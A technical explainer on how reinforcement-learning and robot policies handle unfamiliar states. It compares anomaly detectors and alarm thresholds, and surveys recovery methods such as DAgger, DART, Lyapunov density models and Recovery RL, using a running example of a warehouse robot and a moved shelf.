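If a simulator never moves its shelves, running it more times won't show what happens when a shelf moves. Engineers have to think of an outside change before they can simulate it, and the possible changes have no natural limit. An agent can also reverse some of its own mistakes. A robot that strays into the wrong aisle can often drive back, but it can't undo a new warehouse layout.

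### When the claim holds

None of these studies compares an anomaly that the agent caused with the same anomaly coming from outside. The theory still supports the claim that the loop is harder to handle under fairly specific conditions. One is that engineers keep changing the policy, or the policy keeps learning, and the surroundings respond so strongly that each correction creates a comparable new problem. The other is that training rewards the learner for changing its data. Irreversible effects make either case worse, because engineers can't restore the old conditions to measure what the policy did.

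The claim that the loop is harder to handle is doubtful when the policy and the environment's rules are fixed. The distribution of states is stable, even if it includes many collisions, and engineers can study it by running the policy. A single foreseeable outside change is easier still, since one retraining may be enough. An outside change that is unforeseen or never stops can be harder than either.

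The argument is also about correction between runs, which takes time. Cursor Tab needs one and a half to two hours to release a model and collect the data for its next update, but a robot can drive from a moved shelf into fallen goods within seconds. Neither reweighting nor retraining helps in those seconds, whatever caused the anomaly.

In the shelf example, the outside change is harder to anticipate than the loop. Once engineers add moved shelves and realistic falling goods to their simulator, a policy that drives over shelves will produce the spills and blocked aisles by itself.

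## Detecting trouble before it spreads

Engineers don't have time to retrain a robot that is about to drive over a moved shelf, but an alarm could still stop it. An anomaly detector is a program that runs alongside the policy and gives each step an anomaly score, which should be higher the less the situation resembles normal operation. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Müller and colleagues assume that normal runs are easy to record and anomalies are scarce, so a detector usually has to learn from normal runs alone.

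Researchers often judge a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold, so it can't show when an alarm would go off. Researchers measure that with the detection delay, the number of steps between the start of the anomaly and the first alarm.

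### Three ways to score a step

The simplest detectors measure how far the current state lies from the recorded ones. The Mahalanobis distance is a common choice:

$$z = (x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

Here x lists the current measurements, μ is their average in the recordings, and Σ describes how much they vary and how they vary together. Suppose a robot's distance from the centre of its lane has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, its speed has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second, and the two are unrelated. If the robot is 0.3 metres off centre and moving 0.5 metres per second faster than average, its score is 3² + 1² = 10. This method works badly if the recordings come from two parallel aisles, because the average position is inside the shelves between them. A density detector avoids this problem by estimating how common states like the current one are and giving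 rare states high scores.

Other detectors learn how the world responds to actions. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, trained five networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each network makes 200 random predictions ŝ, and the score is the squared error of the best one:

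$$z_t = \min_{m,k}\,\big\| s_{t+1}-\hat s_{t+1}^{(m,k)} \big\|^2$$

One accurate prediction in 1,000 is enough for a low score. The detector compares its predictions with the actual next state, so it can't score an action until the robot has carried it out.

A window detector computes statistics over the last few steps, such as averages, trends and the strength of oscillations. A related method, CUSUM, adds up small deviations over time:

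$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k)$$

e_t is a measurement such as the prediction error, ν is its normal average, and k is a small allowance for ordinary variation. If a worn wheel raises the error from 1 to 2 and the allowance is 0.5, the total grows by 0.5 per step and reaches a threshold of 5 after ten steps. No single error of 2 would have to be unusual.

The table shows what each approach should detect when the robot itself causes the anomaly. The entries are deductions from how the scores work, not test results.

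| What the robot has done | Distance or density | Transition model | Time window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strayed into an aisle missing from the recordings | Detects it if the state includes position | May miss it, since the robot moves there as usual | May detect it after several steps |
| Knocked goods into the aisle | Detects them if the sensors register them | Detects the collision as it happens | Detects the disrupted movement after several steps |
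| Bent a wheel | Misses it while the policy corrects the drift | Detects it if the bend is large enough | Detects the repeated corrections |
| Kept repeating a failed movement | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it if the window covers several repetitions |

In the shelf example, a density detector that uses camera images could raise an alarm while the robot is still approaching the shelf. A transition-model detector that tracks only the robot's position and speed would detect nothing until the impact.

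### Noise, swapped images and a dilemma

Müller and colleagues complained in 2022 that researchers were testing detectors on anomalies that were too simple and unrealistic. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of this kind. The detector measured the Mahalanobis distance between a game-playing network's internal features and those it normally produced for each action. The anomalies were Atari images with random noise, images with small changes designed to mislead the network, and images from other Atari games.

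Müller and colleagues object that engineers can easily simulate noise and train a network to withstand it, and that an ordinary image-recognition model could probably spot a picture from another game. They also point out that such detectors ignore the order of events. No sequence of moves in *Breakout* leads to a screen from a different game, so a detector's success on swapped images is weak evidence that it would catch anomalies that an agent creates itself.

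Another concern has been called the generalization-detection dilemma. Engineers make agents more robust by training them to ignore differences that don't affect the task. But if a network converts two states into the same internal features, any detector that relies only on those features must give both states the same score. Suppose engineers vary the floor colour at random so that a robot learns to ignore it. If the robot's gearbox then leaks oil, a detector that uses the robot's internal features may not register the dark trail. A detector that reads the camera images directly could register it, but might also raise an alarm at every harmless green floor, and people who receive many false alarms stop paying attention.

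Müller and colleagues suspect that the best solution combines an agent that acts sensibly in unfamiliar situations with a detector that still reports those situations. They leave open whether training for robustness makes detection worse.

### From sensor noise to changed physics

Haider and colleagues moved the tests closer to real faults by changing the physics of four simulated control tasks at a random moment in each run. They altered the robot's mass, distorted its actions or applied an outside force. When they changed these values by only 1%, the policies earned almost the same reward as before, and the transition-model detector performed close to chance (AUROC 0.47 to 0.58). Haider and colleagues consider this acceptable because there is little need to report a change that the policy can handle. This reasoning partly resolves the dilemma, but it does not cover dangers outside the agent's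 task, such as the forest fire beside the highway.

When changes were severe, the transition-model detector scored between 0.85 and 0.96, compared with 0.39 to 0.69 for a simple density detector. The density detector did worst on Cartpole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart. At the start of each run, the cart briefly moves into a stable position. These early states are rare in the recordings, so the detector rated them as more anomalous than the actual anomalies. The policy also counteracted even strong disturbances, which kept the cart in familiar states. A density detector could similarly miss a bent wheel on a robot that steers to compensate for it.

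Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the faults in such tests had no pattern over time, whereas a smudge on a camera lens, for example, distorts successive images in a similar way. They built tests with noise from the start, in which each noise value began to depend on earlier ones partway through the run. Their detector, DEXTER, computes hundreds of statistics for each measurement over the last ten steps. It then uses isolation forests, which split the data at random and treat a point as unusual if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the rest.

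When the noise affected only Cartpole's observations, DEXTER scored 0.81 to 0.93 and the transition model scored 0.51 to 0.62. The transition model did better on Haider and colleagues' severe Cartpole faults, scoring 0.90 to 1.00 compared with 0.55 to 0.71 for DEXTER. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

*DEEDEE* replaces DEXTER's hundreds of statistics with two: the average over the window and a measure of how similar the latest value is to the others. In the tests with patterned noise, it had a higher AUROC than DEXTER in 16 of 24 cases and tied in one. It took about two seconds to train, compared with four minutes for the transition model and 20 minutes for DEXTER. But on severe faults in Reacher, a simulated robot arm, it scored only 0.65 to 0.72, while the transition model scored at least 0.95 on four of the five faults. The paper leaves open whether DEEDEE can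 distinguish different kinds of noise or only detect that noise has appeared.

### Eight detectors on a simulated lander

Mittag and colleagues compared all three approaches on LunarLander, where a policy fires one of three engines, or none, to land a spacecraft. They trained one policy until it landed reliably and fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs. They tested each detector on nine anomalies, with 20 runs per anomaly. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, and the anomaly began at step 166.

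Five of the anomalies were added to finished recordings: random noise, measurements that dropped to zero, measurements shuffled in time, a sudden shift in all measurements, and a delay of up to ten steps. The other four were applied while the policy was flying: a stuck engine command, larger movements than normal throughout, larger movements only when the main engine fired, and movements that grew gradually over 200 steps.

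Some scores rise towards the end of even a normal run, which can make a detector look better than it is. Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each anomalous score with the score at the same step of a normal run. This reduced the AUROC of a detector that measures how quickly similar paths diverge from 0.901 to 0.539.

The table gives averages over all nine anomalies. The last column shows how many normal steps a detector would flag if engineers set its threshold low enough to catch 95% of anomalous steps.

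| What the detector measures | AUROC | Detection delay (steps) | Normal steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of a transition model | 0.874 | 271.9 | 38% |
| Statistics over a time window | 0.839 | 49.2 | 38% |
| Density of states | 0.730 | 163.1 | 61% |
| Disagreement among several prediction models | 0.720 | 131.6 | 64% |
| Error in reconstructing the input from a compressed version | 0.705 | 130.3 | 67% |
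| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 108.9 | 74% |
| Divergence of similar paths | 0.539 | 261.6 | 74% |
| Accumulated deviations (CUSUM) | 0.495 | 145.5 | 81% |

A run without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps, the time from the start of the anomaly to the end of the run. The transition model's average delay of 271.9 steps is therefore close to the maximum.

The window detector had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on noise, missing measurements and shuffled measurements, and raised an alarm within about a step. The density detector did equally well on the sudden shift. Delayed measurements were much harder to detect, with a best AUROC of 0.697, because each delayed state looks normal by itself. The next table covers the four anomalies that Mittag and colleagues applied during flight.

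| Anomaly | Detector with the highest AUROC | Its AUROC | Its delay | Shortest delay of any detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck engine command | Density | 0.919 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| All movements larger | Transition model | 0.927 | 297.3 | 26.9 |
| Larger only with the main engine | Transition model | 0.636 | 334.0 | 145.9 |
| Gradual growth | Transition model | 0.869 | 326.1 | 81.3 |

The stuck engine is most like the loop in the shelf example, because the craft drifts into unusual states while the policy keeps responding. The density detector picks up this drift but not the engine fault that causes it. Wibowo and colleagues leave for future work the more general problem of identifying which part of the process has changed.

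The results come from one policy in one environment, with a state of only eight numbers. As in the tests of Haider and colleagues, DEXTER and DEEDEE, the experimenters imposed every anomaly, so the results don't show how well a detector would pick up an anomaly that began with the policy's own mistake.

### Why the best ranking came with the slowest alarm

The transition model was slow to detect anomalies because Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score in a separate set of normal data, whereas most of the other detectors used a high percentile. Suppose normal scores lie between 0 and 3, apart from a single peak of 20 during a rough landing, and anomalous scores lie between 5 and 15. The AUROC is almost perfect, but with a threshold of 20 the alarm never goes off.

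A lower threshold would give faster alarms but more false ones. If each normal step has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, 97% of normal 334-step runs will contain at least one false alarm. A short delay also does not show that a detector works, because one that raises alarms at random on 2% of steps would have an average delay of 49 steps. The window detector clearly did better than random alarms, since its AUROC was high and its delays ranged from almost zero for the easy anomalies to 224.7 steps for the hardest. CUSUM, however, detected the main-engine fault fastest even though its AUROC was 0.470, slightly worse than guessing.

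Haider and colleagues had already noticed the weakness of setting the threshold at the maximum normal score. This rule worked reasonably well on three of their tasks, but on the fourth, a running robot, a threshold at the average normal score gave a much better balance between missed anomalies and false alarms. Runs on that task were at least five times as long, so the normal data contained more peaks and the maximum was higher. Collecting more normal data can therefore make a detector that uses this rule slower to flag anomalies.

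Nasvytis and colleagues tried a different rule with the transition model, accumulating its scores with CUSUM and choosing a threshold intended to cause a false alarm in 1% of normal runs. On severe Cartpole faults, the alarm came after one to three steps on average. But on Reacher, the average was above 190 steps for three of the four severe faults with an AUROC of at least 0.95. The maximum was about 200, so the detector usually raised no alarm on those three faults. Changing the threshold rule therefore does not always solve the problem.

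### A race between alarm and harm

Whether a delay of 49 steps is short enough depends on how soon the anomaly does damage. Suppose that at every step after the anomaly begins, an alarm goes off with probability a and harm occurs with probability h, independently of each other. The waiting times then follow geometric distributions with averages of 1/a and 1/h. The race ends at the first step on which at least one of the two happens, and the alarm wins if harm does not occur on that step:

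$$P(\text{alarm first}) = \frac{a\,(1-h)}{a+h-ah}$$

If the alarm takes 49 steps on average and harm takes 20, the alarm comes first about 28% of the time. The table gives the result for other averages.

| Average time to alarm | Harm after 20 steps on average | Harm after 200 steps on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 79% | 98% |
| 49 steps | 28% | 80% |
| 272 steps | 7% | 42% |

The robot also needs time to respond. If it takes five steps to stop, the alarm comes early enough in 22% of cases instead of 28%.

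This example is an illustration, not an estimate for real robots. The 49 steps come from the simulated lander, and the 20 steps are invented. The times to alarm and to harm are also unlikely to be independent, because a violent collision is easy to detect and does damage quickly.

In the shelf example, an alarm at the moved shelf could prevent the collision. An alarm that comes only after the goods have fallen is too late to prevent the collision, but it may still keep the robot from driving into the fallen goods. What the robot should do after an alarm is a separate problem.

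### Robot arms that fail by themselves

Research on robot arms comes closer to testing self-generated anomalies. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) recorded 500 attempts by each of three robot policies, π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA, at ten simulated tasks. They injected no faults, yet the policies failed in 19%, 39% and 46% of attempts, respectively. The researchers checked the recordings frame by frame and marked when each robot first clearly departed from its task and, if it recovered and succeeded, when it got back on course.

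These marks show when a robot was failing, which isn't quite the same as being in an unfamiliar state. The policies also learned mainly from demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. But the test still covers trouble that a policy gets into through its own actions. The table gives the AUROC for single time steps on tasks left out of the detectors' training.

| Detector | What it uses | π0 | π0-FAST | OpenVLA |
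|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC (fast version) | Disagreement between successive action plans | 0.642 | 0.839 | – |
| LogpZO, from FAIL-Detect | Distance from successful runs | 0.698 | 0.745 | 0.634 |
| SAFE | The policy's internal features, with a success or failure label for each run | 0.766 | 0.819 | 0.647 |
| FailureSpot | The same features, with some failures marked step by step | 0.905 | 0.858 | 0.630 |

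SAFE labels every step of a failed attempt as a failure, including the beginning, when the robot is still doing well. FailureSpot first learns from irregularities in the robot's planned actions. People then mark where failure starts in a small share of the training runs, chosen because the detector's predictions are least certain there. This helped greatly with π0 but not with OpenVLA, which plans only one action at a time and so gives the detector less to compare.

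The policies failed in different ways. π0 often repeated the same unsuccessful grasp, π0-FAST tended to swing its arm around, and OpenVLA often stopped moving. Repeated grasps produce consistent plans, which probably explains why STAC did much worse on π0 than on π0-FAST. A version of FailureSpot that learned only from irregular actions scored 0.307 on π0, well below chance, apparently because it treated the steady repetition as normal. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), addresses this gap by combining STAC with a vision-language model that checks the video for progress on the task.

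All these methods assess what has happened so far or what the policy is planning. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also predicts where the plan will lead. One network estimates the risk of failure from the current camera image. Another uses the planned actions to predict the first network's internal summary of the scene after the robot has carried them out, and the system scores that prediction in the same way. The system raises an alarm if either risk is too high. In principle, such a monitor could stop a robot before it hits the shelf, which a detector that waits for the actual next state cannot do.

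The next table compares this method with earlier ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed attempts with an alarm and the share of successful attempts without one. The time of the first alarm is a percentage of the attempt's length, averaged over failed attempts. A failure with no alarm counts as 100%.

| Detector | OpenVLA: accuracy | OpenVLA: first alarm | π0: accuracy | π0: first alarm |
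|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogpZO | 0.531 | 81% | 0.862 | 45% |
| FIPER (unusual images and uncertain actions) | 0.808 | 81% | 0.866 | 52% |
| SAFE | 0.687 | 64% | 0.869 | 38% |
| ReAP | 0.770 | 33% | 0.865 | 40% |

As on the lander, the most accurate detector was not always the fastest. FIPER was the most accurate on OpenVLA, but its first alarm came on average four fifths of the way through an attempt. ReAP raised the alarm much earlier on OpenVLA and was slightly less accurate. On π0, it was no better than SAFE. Liu and colleagues measure time from the start of the attempt, so some early alarms may have come before anything had gone wrong. ReAP learns from failed attempts. A policy that fails half the time provides plenty of them, but there would be few examples of an accident that happens once a year.

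Both studies set their thresholds with conformal prediction, which uses successful runs to limit false alarms. In its simplest form, engineers record the highest score in each of 99 successful runs and use the fifth highest as the threshold. A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm, provided it comes from the same conditions as the others. That condition no longer holds if a shelf has been moved or the robot has bent one of its own wheels. *SAFECAST* (2026) examines whether training on deliberately altered examples makes failure detectors more reliable when conditions change.

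## Keeping an agent in familiar states and bringing it back

Raising an alarm when the robot reaches the moved shelf helps only if the robot then does something better than drive on. Engineers can train the policy on more kinds of trouble beforehand, restrict the robot to routes that stay in familiar states, give it a way to return to those states, or let it keep learning while it works. If none of this succeeds, the robot has to stop or call a person.

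### Shifted pictures of a road

ALVINN was a neural network that steered a van using camera images of 30 by 32 pixels. Its first version learned from 1,200 artificial road scenes. In 1989, Pomerleau noted in *ALVINN* that a network learning from a human driver would need examples of returning to the middle of the road after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving. A competent driver seldom provides examples of such recoveries.

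In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), Pomerleau generated the missing examples. For each camera picture, the program made 14 more, seven shifted to the left and seven to the right in steps of 0.25 metres, as if the van were up to 1.75 metres off its course. It also adjusted the driver's steering direction to allow for the shift. In the 1989 version, the correct answer was the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. For a van one metre off centre and parallel to the road, that is an arc with a radius of 25 metres.

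The network learned while a person drove for about five minutes at 4 miles per hour. It then steered the van for up to half a mile on several kinds of road, at up to 20 miles per hour. Pomerleau did not compare it with a network trained without shifted pictures, so the drives do not show how much the shifting contributed.

The method works because a program can calculate what a camera slightly to the left would have seen and how to steer from there. The program can't use the same calculation to work out what an aisle full of fallen goods would look like or how to drive through it.

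### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues proposed, collects real examples of the learner's mistakes. In its simplest form it works as follows.

1. The expert performs the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. The policy runs by itself, and the engineers record every state it reaches.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those states.
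4. The engineers add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that does best in a final check.

Let ε_N be the lowest average error rate that any single policy could achieve on the states from all N rounds. As before, u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies satisfies

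$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + \text{constant}$$

With u = 10, T = 1,000 and ε_N = 0.001, the extra cost is at most about 10 plus the constant, while the quadratic bound for behaviour cloning allows 1,000 at the same error rate. Using the same error rate for both somewhat favours DAgger, because ε_N includes the awkward states that the learner reached and is likely to be higher than an error rate on the expert's states alone. DAgger's advantage disappears if one mistake can block the only aisle.

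Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a driving game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps from the human expert, because the laps were all similar. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 pictures per round, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off. At five steering commands per second, 15 laps amount to roughly 50 minutes of the expert's time.

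In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A policy that copied it often got stuck right against an obstacle, a position missing from the expert's data. DAgger's early policies also got stuck, but the expert then supplied moves for those positions, and later policies learned from them how to get free. The average distance per stage reached 2,980, out of about 4,250. It rose slightly, to 3,030, when the expert also made some of the moves in the early rounds (half in the second and a quarter in the third). Ross and colleagues suggest that this freed Mario sooner and produced more varied data.

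A person can't answer thousands of questions as easily as a planning program can. Spencer and colleagues point out that human experts would have to give quick commands without controlling the machine themselves, which is mentally demanding. In *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021), Oh, Sasaki and colleagues add that somebody has to run a poorly trained robot to collect the data. To learn with DAgger what to do among fallen goods, a warehouse robot would first have to knock some down, or its engineers would have to stage the scene.

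### Disturbing the expert

The method that Zhang and colleagues analysed adds noise to the expert's actions, which also produces examples of recovery. The expert stays in control throughout, so nobody has to run an unfinished policy.

*DART* (2017) introduced a way to choose the strength of the noise, which should resemble the learner's own errors. As Oh and colleagues describe it, the method compares the current policy's actions with the expert's and sets the variance of the next round's noise to fit the differences. For a single action such as a steering angle, this comes to

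$$\sigma^2_{k+1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\pi_k(s_i)-a_i^*\big)^2$$

Here π_k is the policy after round k, and a*_i is the expert's intended action in state s_i. If the policy's steering typically differs from the expert's by 2 degrees, the next round's noise has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, so the noise shrinks as the policy becomes more accurate.

*DART* reports an average improvement of 62% over behaviour cloning on a real robot that picked objects out of clutter. On tasks such as controlling a simulated humanoid, the noise lowered the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, whereas the policies DAgger ran earned 80% less than the expert. But a policy trained with small disturbances mostly learns small corrections. For example, noise that pushes a robot a few centimetres out of its lane produces no recordings of a collision.

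Oh and colleagues object that the method assumes one best action in each state. A driver might pass a shelf on the left one day and on the right the next, and a policy that averages the two would drive into the shelf. They propose a policy that can represent several good actions, and they learn the noise level together with the policy.

### Staying familiar for the whole journey

More training data makes more states familiar, but engineers can also keep the agent out of unfamiliar ones. A simple rule would allow only actions that are common in the data, but a common action can still lead to a state where every further action is rare.

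Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, therefore score an action by the rarest situation that the agent will have to pass through afterwards, assuming that it chooses the best possible route. In control theory, a Lyapunov function assigns each state a kind of energy that a good controller can keep from rising. Kang and colleagues replace energy with rarity. If P(s, a) is the density of a state and action in the training data, and s′ is the next state, their score is

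$$G(s,a) = \max\Big\{-\log P(s,a),\; \min_{a'} G(s',a')\Big\}$$

A high score means the agent can't avoid something rare. The computation starts with −log P for every state and action, then applies the formula repeatedly. After k rounds, each score covers the next k steps.

Suppose a robot at a junction may only do things with a density of at least 0.05. The densities in the table are invented.

| Action | Density of the action itself | Lowest density later, on the best route | Allowed by the simple rule | Allowed by the Lyapunov density model |
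|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0.30 | 0.001 | Yes | No |
| Turn right | 0.10 | 0.08 | Yes | Yes |

If an action's score is at most −log c, some next action's score is too, so the agent can keep the density at c or above forever by always choosing such an action. Looking a fixed number of steps ahead with the simple rule does not guarantee this. For any such number, Kang and colleagues construct a case where the density falls below c just after the last step checked, even for a planner that knows the data and the dynamics exactly.

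The full guarantee holds only if the score is exact and the environment has no randomness. In practice, a neural network estimates the score from recordings, and the theory then often includes a discount factor γ, which weakens the guarantee over time. Even without learning error, a threshold of c guarantees a density of only c raised to the power γ⁻ᵗ after t steps. With c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is about 0.000003 after 100 steps. The agent can renew the guarantee if it later finds another action that meets the threshold.

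Kang and colleagues tested the Lyapunov density model on a simulated hopper, a lunar lander and a model of diabetes treatment. In each case, a planner used a learned model of the dynamics to choose actions. The planner rarely succeeded without a constraint. It did better when it had to avoid rare actions, or actions on which several learned models disagreed, and best with the Lyapunov density model. Disagreement between models is a common measure of uncertainty, but filtering actions by it, like filtering out rare actions, doesn't account for where an action eventually leads.

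The threshold needs careful adjustment. The hopper fell over with a loose threshold, hopped to its goal with a medium one, and stood still with the strictest. Standing still kept it in familiar states but did not accomplish the task.

The guarantee also doesn't cover an agent that is already outside the permitted states, and a worker who moves a shelf can put a robot there without any action of its own. The problem is worse if the robot's state contains only its coordinates, because the floor now under the shelf is one of the most familiar places in the data, and the constraint will let the robot drive straight into the shelf.

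### A second policy that takes over

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, divide the work between two policies. The task policy pursues the reward, and the recovery policy tries only to reduce danger. A third network, the safety critic, estimates the risk of a violation, such as hitting a wall:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

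c_t is 1 if the current state is a violation and 0 otherwise, and γ_risk is a discount factor that gives distant violations less weight. At every step, the task policy proposes an action. If its estimated risk is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

The threshold and the discount factor, γ_risk, determine how early the recovery policy takes over. If a collision is certain in k steps, the risk is γ_risk^k. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3, the recovery policy takes over five steps before the collision, since 0.8⁵ is 0.33 and 0.8⁶ is only 0.26. Five steps are enough for a robot that can stop in three, but not for one that needs ten.

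Before the agent trains on the task, the critic and the recovery policy learn from recorded violations. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues collected these by steering the agent towards the nearest obstacle. In a task where the agent had to lift one block without toppling others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough, but results were much worse without this preparation.

On six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations during training was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a real surgical research robot that had to avoid obstacles, its ratio was about three times that of the next best method, though each method had only three runs.

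In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to avoid it. In the block-lifting tasks, a recovery policy that planned with a learned model of the dynamics did better than one that did not. Every run ended at the first violation, so "recovery" here means avoiding a collision at the last moment, and the experiments do not test what a robot can do after a violation.

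### Pausing, nudging and starting again

*Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that doesn't need recorded violations. It compares each camera image with images from normal runs and reacts if even the closest match is too different. The robot first pauses for four to five seconds. If the anomaly persists, it moves its arm slightly, by about 2 centimetres in the main test. If that fails, it returns to a starting position similar to those from which it has succeeded before.

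The experimenters tested the system on two real robot arms, one reaching for a door handle and the other putting an object in a bowl. In most trials, they caused the anomaly themselves, for example by holding a hand in front of the camera or taking the bowl away. With recovery, success rose from 0% to 75% of 20 trials on the door task, and from 48% to 60% of 25 trials on the bowl task. The improvement on the bowl task is only three trials, so chance could explain it.

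| Response | Door: attempts | Door: successes | Bowl: attempts | Bowl: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 48 | 3 | 37 | 3 |
| Small movement | 45 | 3 | 31 | 2 |
| New start | 42 | 9 | 29 | 7 |

Starting again looks like by far the most effective response, but it was always tried last, when a temporary obstruction was more likely to have cleared. In the bowl task, the experimenters left their disturbances in place for five to eight seconds, so many pauses may have ended before the disturbance did. Santhanam and colleagues recommend testing each response separately.

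Many recovery attempts were also unnecessary. In a separate check on the door task, about a quarter of the images that the detector flagged were normal, and it missed 18% of the anomalous images. Some door trials failed because the detector missed an anomaly and the arm hit the handle.

The method assumes that the robot can return to a good starting position and that the task will still be possible from there. Fallen goods may make the task impossible even after the robot returns, because they stay where they fell, unlike a hand that temporarily blocks the camera.

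### Repairs while the robot runs

A robot with a bent wheel or a displaced sensor has to change its policy, because moving it to a new starting position doesn't remove the fault. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this without an expert. The controller is a group of networks, each taking input from a different random selection of the sensors. If one sensor fails, the networks that don't use it are unaffected.

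Each network predicts an action and a variance that expresses its uncertainty. The controller goes through the networks in turn and combines their predictions:

$$k_n = \frac{\bar\sigma^2_{n-1}}{\bar\sigma^2_{n-1}+\sigma_n^2}, \qquad \bar\mu_n = \bar\mu_{n-1} + k_n\,(\mu_n-\bar\mu_{n-1})$$

μ_n and σ_n² are the action and variance from network n, and the symbols with bars are the combined values. Suppose the networks so far favour steering 2 degrees to the left with a variance of 1, and the next one, misled by a faulty sensor, proposes 10 degrees. If its variance is 9, k is 0.1 and the result moves only to 2.8 degrees. After every step, the controller adjusts each network towards the final combined action.

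Lemmel and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot that could not walk once one leg sensor had a constant error. Over 100 further episodes of learning, groups whose networks each saw about 50% or 70% of the sensors recovered almost all of their original performance. A group whose networks saw every sensor did not recover, and no group recovered without further learning. When a leg sensor failed completely, recovery was only partial.

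The controller updates at every step, but a full repair took many episodes, and the simulator put the robot back on its feet between them. The method also depends on misled networks having high uncertainty. If the misled network in the steering example had a variance of 1 instead of 9, the result would be 6 degrees, and the other networks would then learn to steer too far. Lemmel and colleagues have not tested faults in several sensors at once, changes that depend on the agent's own actions, or a physical robot, and a collision could easily involve all three.

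Adaptation can also make a dangerous condition look normal. Suppose a wheel is slowly coming loose, so that the robot's prediction error rises by 0.01 per step. A CUSUM detector with a fixed normal average and an allowance of 0.5 will eventually raise an alarm. But if the detector also adapts, moving its average 5% of the way towards the latest error at each step, the average never falls more than 0.2 behind. This gap is smaller than the allowance, so the detector raises no alarm until the wheel comes off. Engineers can reduce this risk by letting the policy adapt while keeping the detector fixed, and by treating a large change in the policy as a warning in itself.

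### The shelf accident, step by step

The accident begins when a worker moves the shelf, which the robot's control program cannot prevent. The table shows what each approach could do afterwards. The entries are deduced from how the methods work, not from tests.

| Approach | The robot nears the shelf | Goods block the way | The robot is damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider training | Drives around it, if training included moved shelves | Finds a way through, if training included fallen goods | Compensates, if training included similar damage |
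| Constraint on the whole path | Turns away, if its sensors register the shelf and a familiar route remains | Offers no guarantee, since the robot is already in unfamiliar states | Offers no guarantee, since actions now have different effects |
| Recovery policy | Brakes, if the critic has learned from similar collisions | Backs out, if the way behind is clear | May fail, since it learned on a sound robot |
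| Adaptation | Is probably too slow | Can't clear the aisle | May learn to compensate for a displaced sensor |

The first column matters most, because a robot that avoids the shelf never deals with fallen goods or a bent wheel. Wider training has the best evidence there, but only for kinds of trouble that the engineers thought of or the learner happened to produce. A constraint or a critic may catch other kinds. Once the goods have blocked the only aisle and bent a wheel, the robot probably needs a person to help it.

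### Stopping and calling a person

If a recovery policy is too hard to learn, Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest using their system to call a human supervisor. Lemmel and colleagues tested a similar handover in simulation as a way to train the group of networks. An expert takes control if the networks' combined action is too uncertain or too far from the expert's. The second check needs the expert's action at every step, which is easy to get when the expert is a program. Lemmel and colleagues note that a robot that has run unattended for a week has no expert at hand, and that people are bad at specifying commands for many joints at once.

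Stopping is usually a good choice for a slow robot in front of a moved shelf, though it makes the delivery late. Stopping is less safe in a busy aisle. Suppose driving on carries a 5% chance of a collision, while a stopped robot has a 0.2% chance per minute that another vehicle will hit it. If both collisions are equally bad, stopping is safer only if help arrives within about 25 minutes.

Help may be slow when many robots need it at once. One operator who spends two minutes on each call can handle 30 an hour. If a change in the warehouse produces 100 calls an hour, the queue grows by 70 an hour, and a robot that calls after about 11 minutes waits more than 25 minutes. The waiting robots can also block others. Waymo's cars faced a similar backlog when traffic lights failed in San Francisco.

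A two-legged robot or a flying drone can't make itself safe by switching off its motors, so its fallback has to be another policy, such as sitting down or landing. That policy has to work in the same unfamiliar state that made the robot or drone stop its task.
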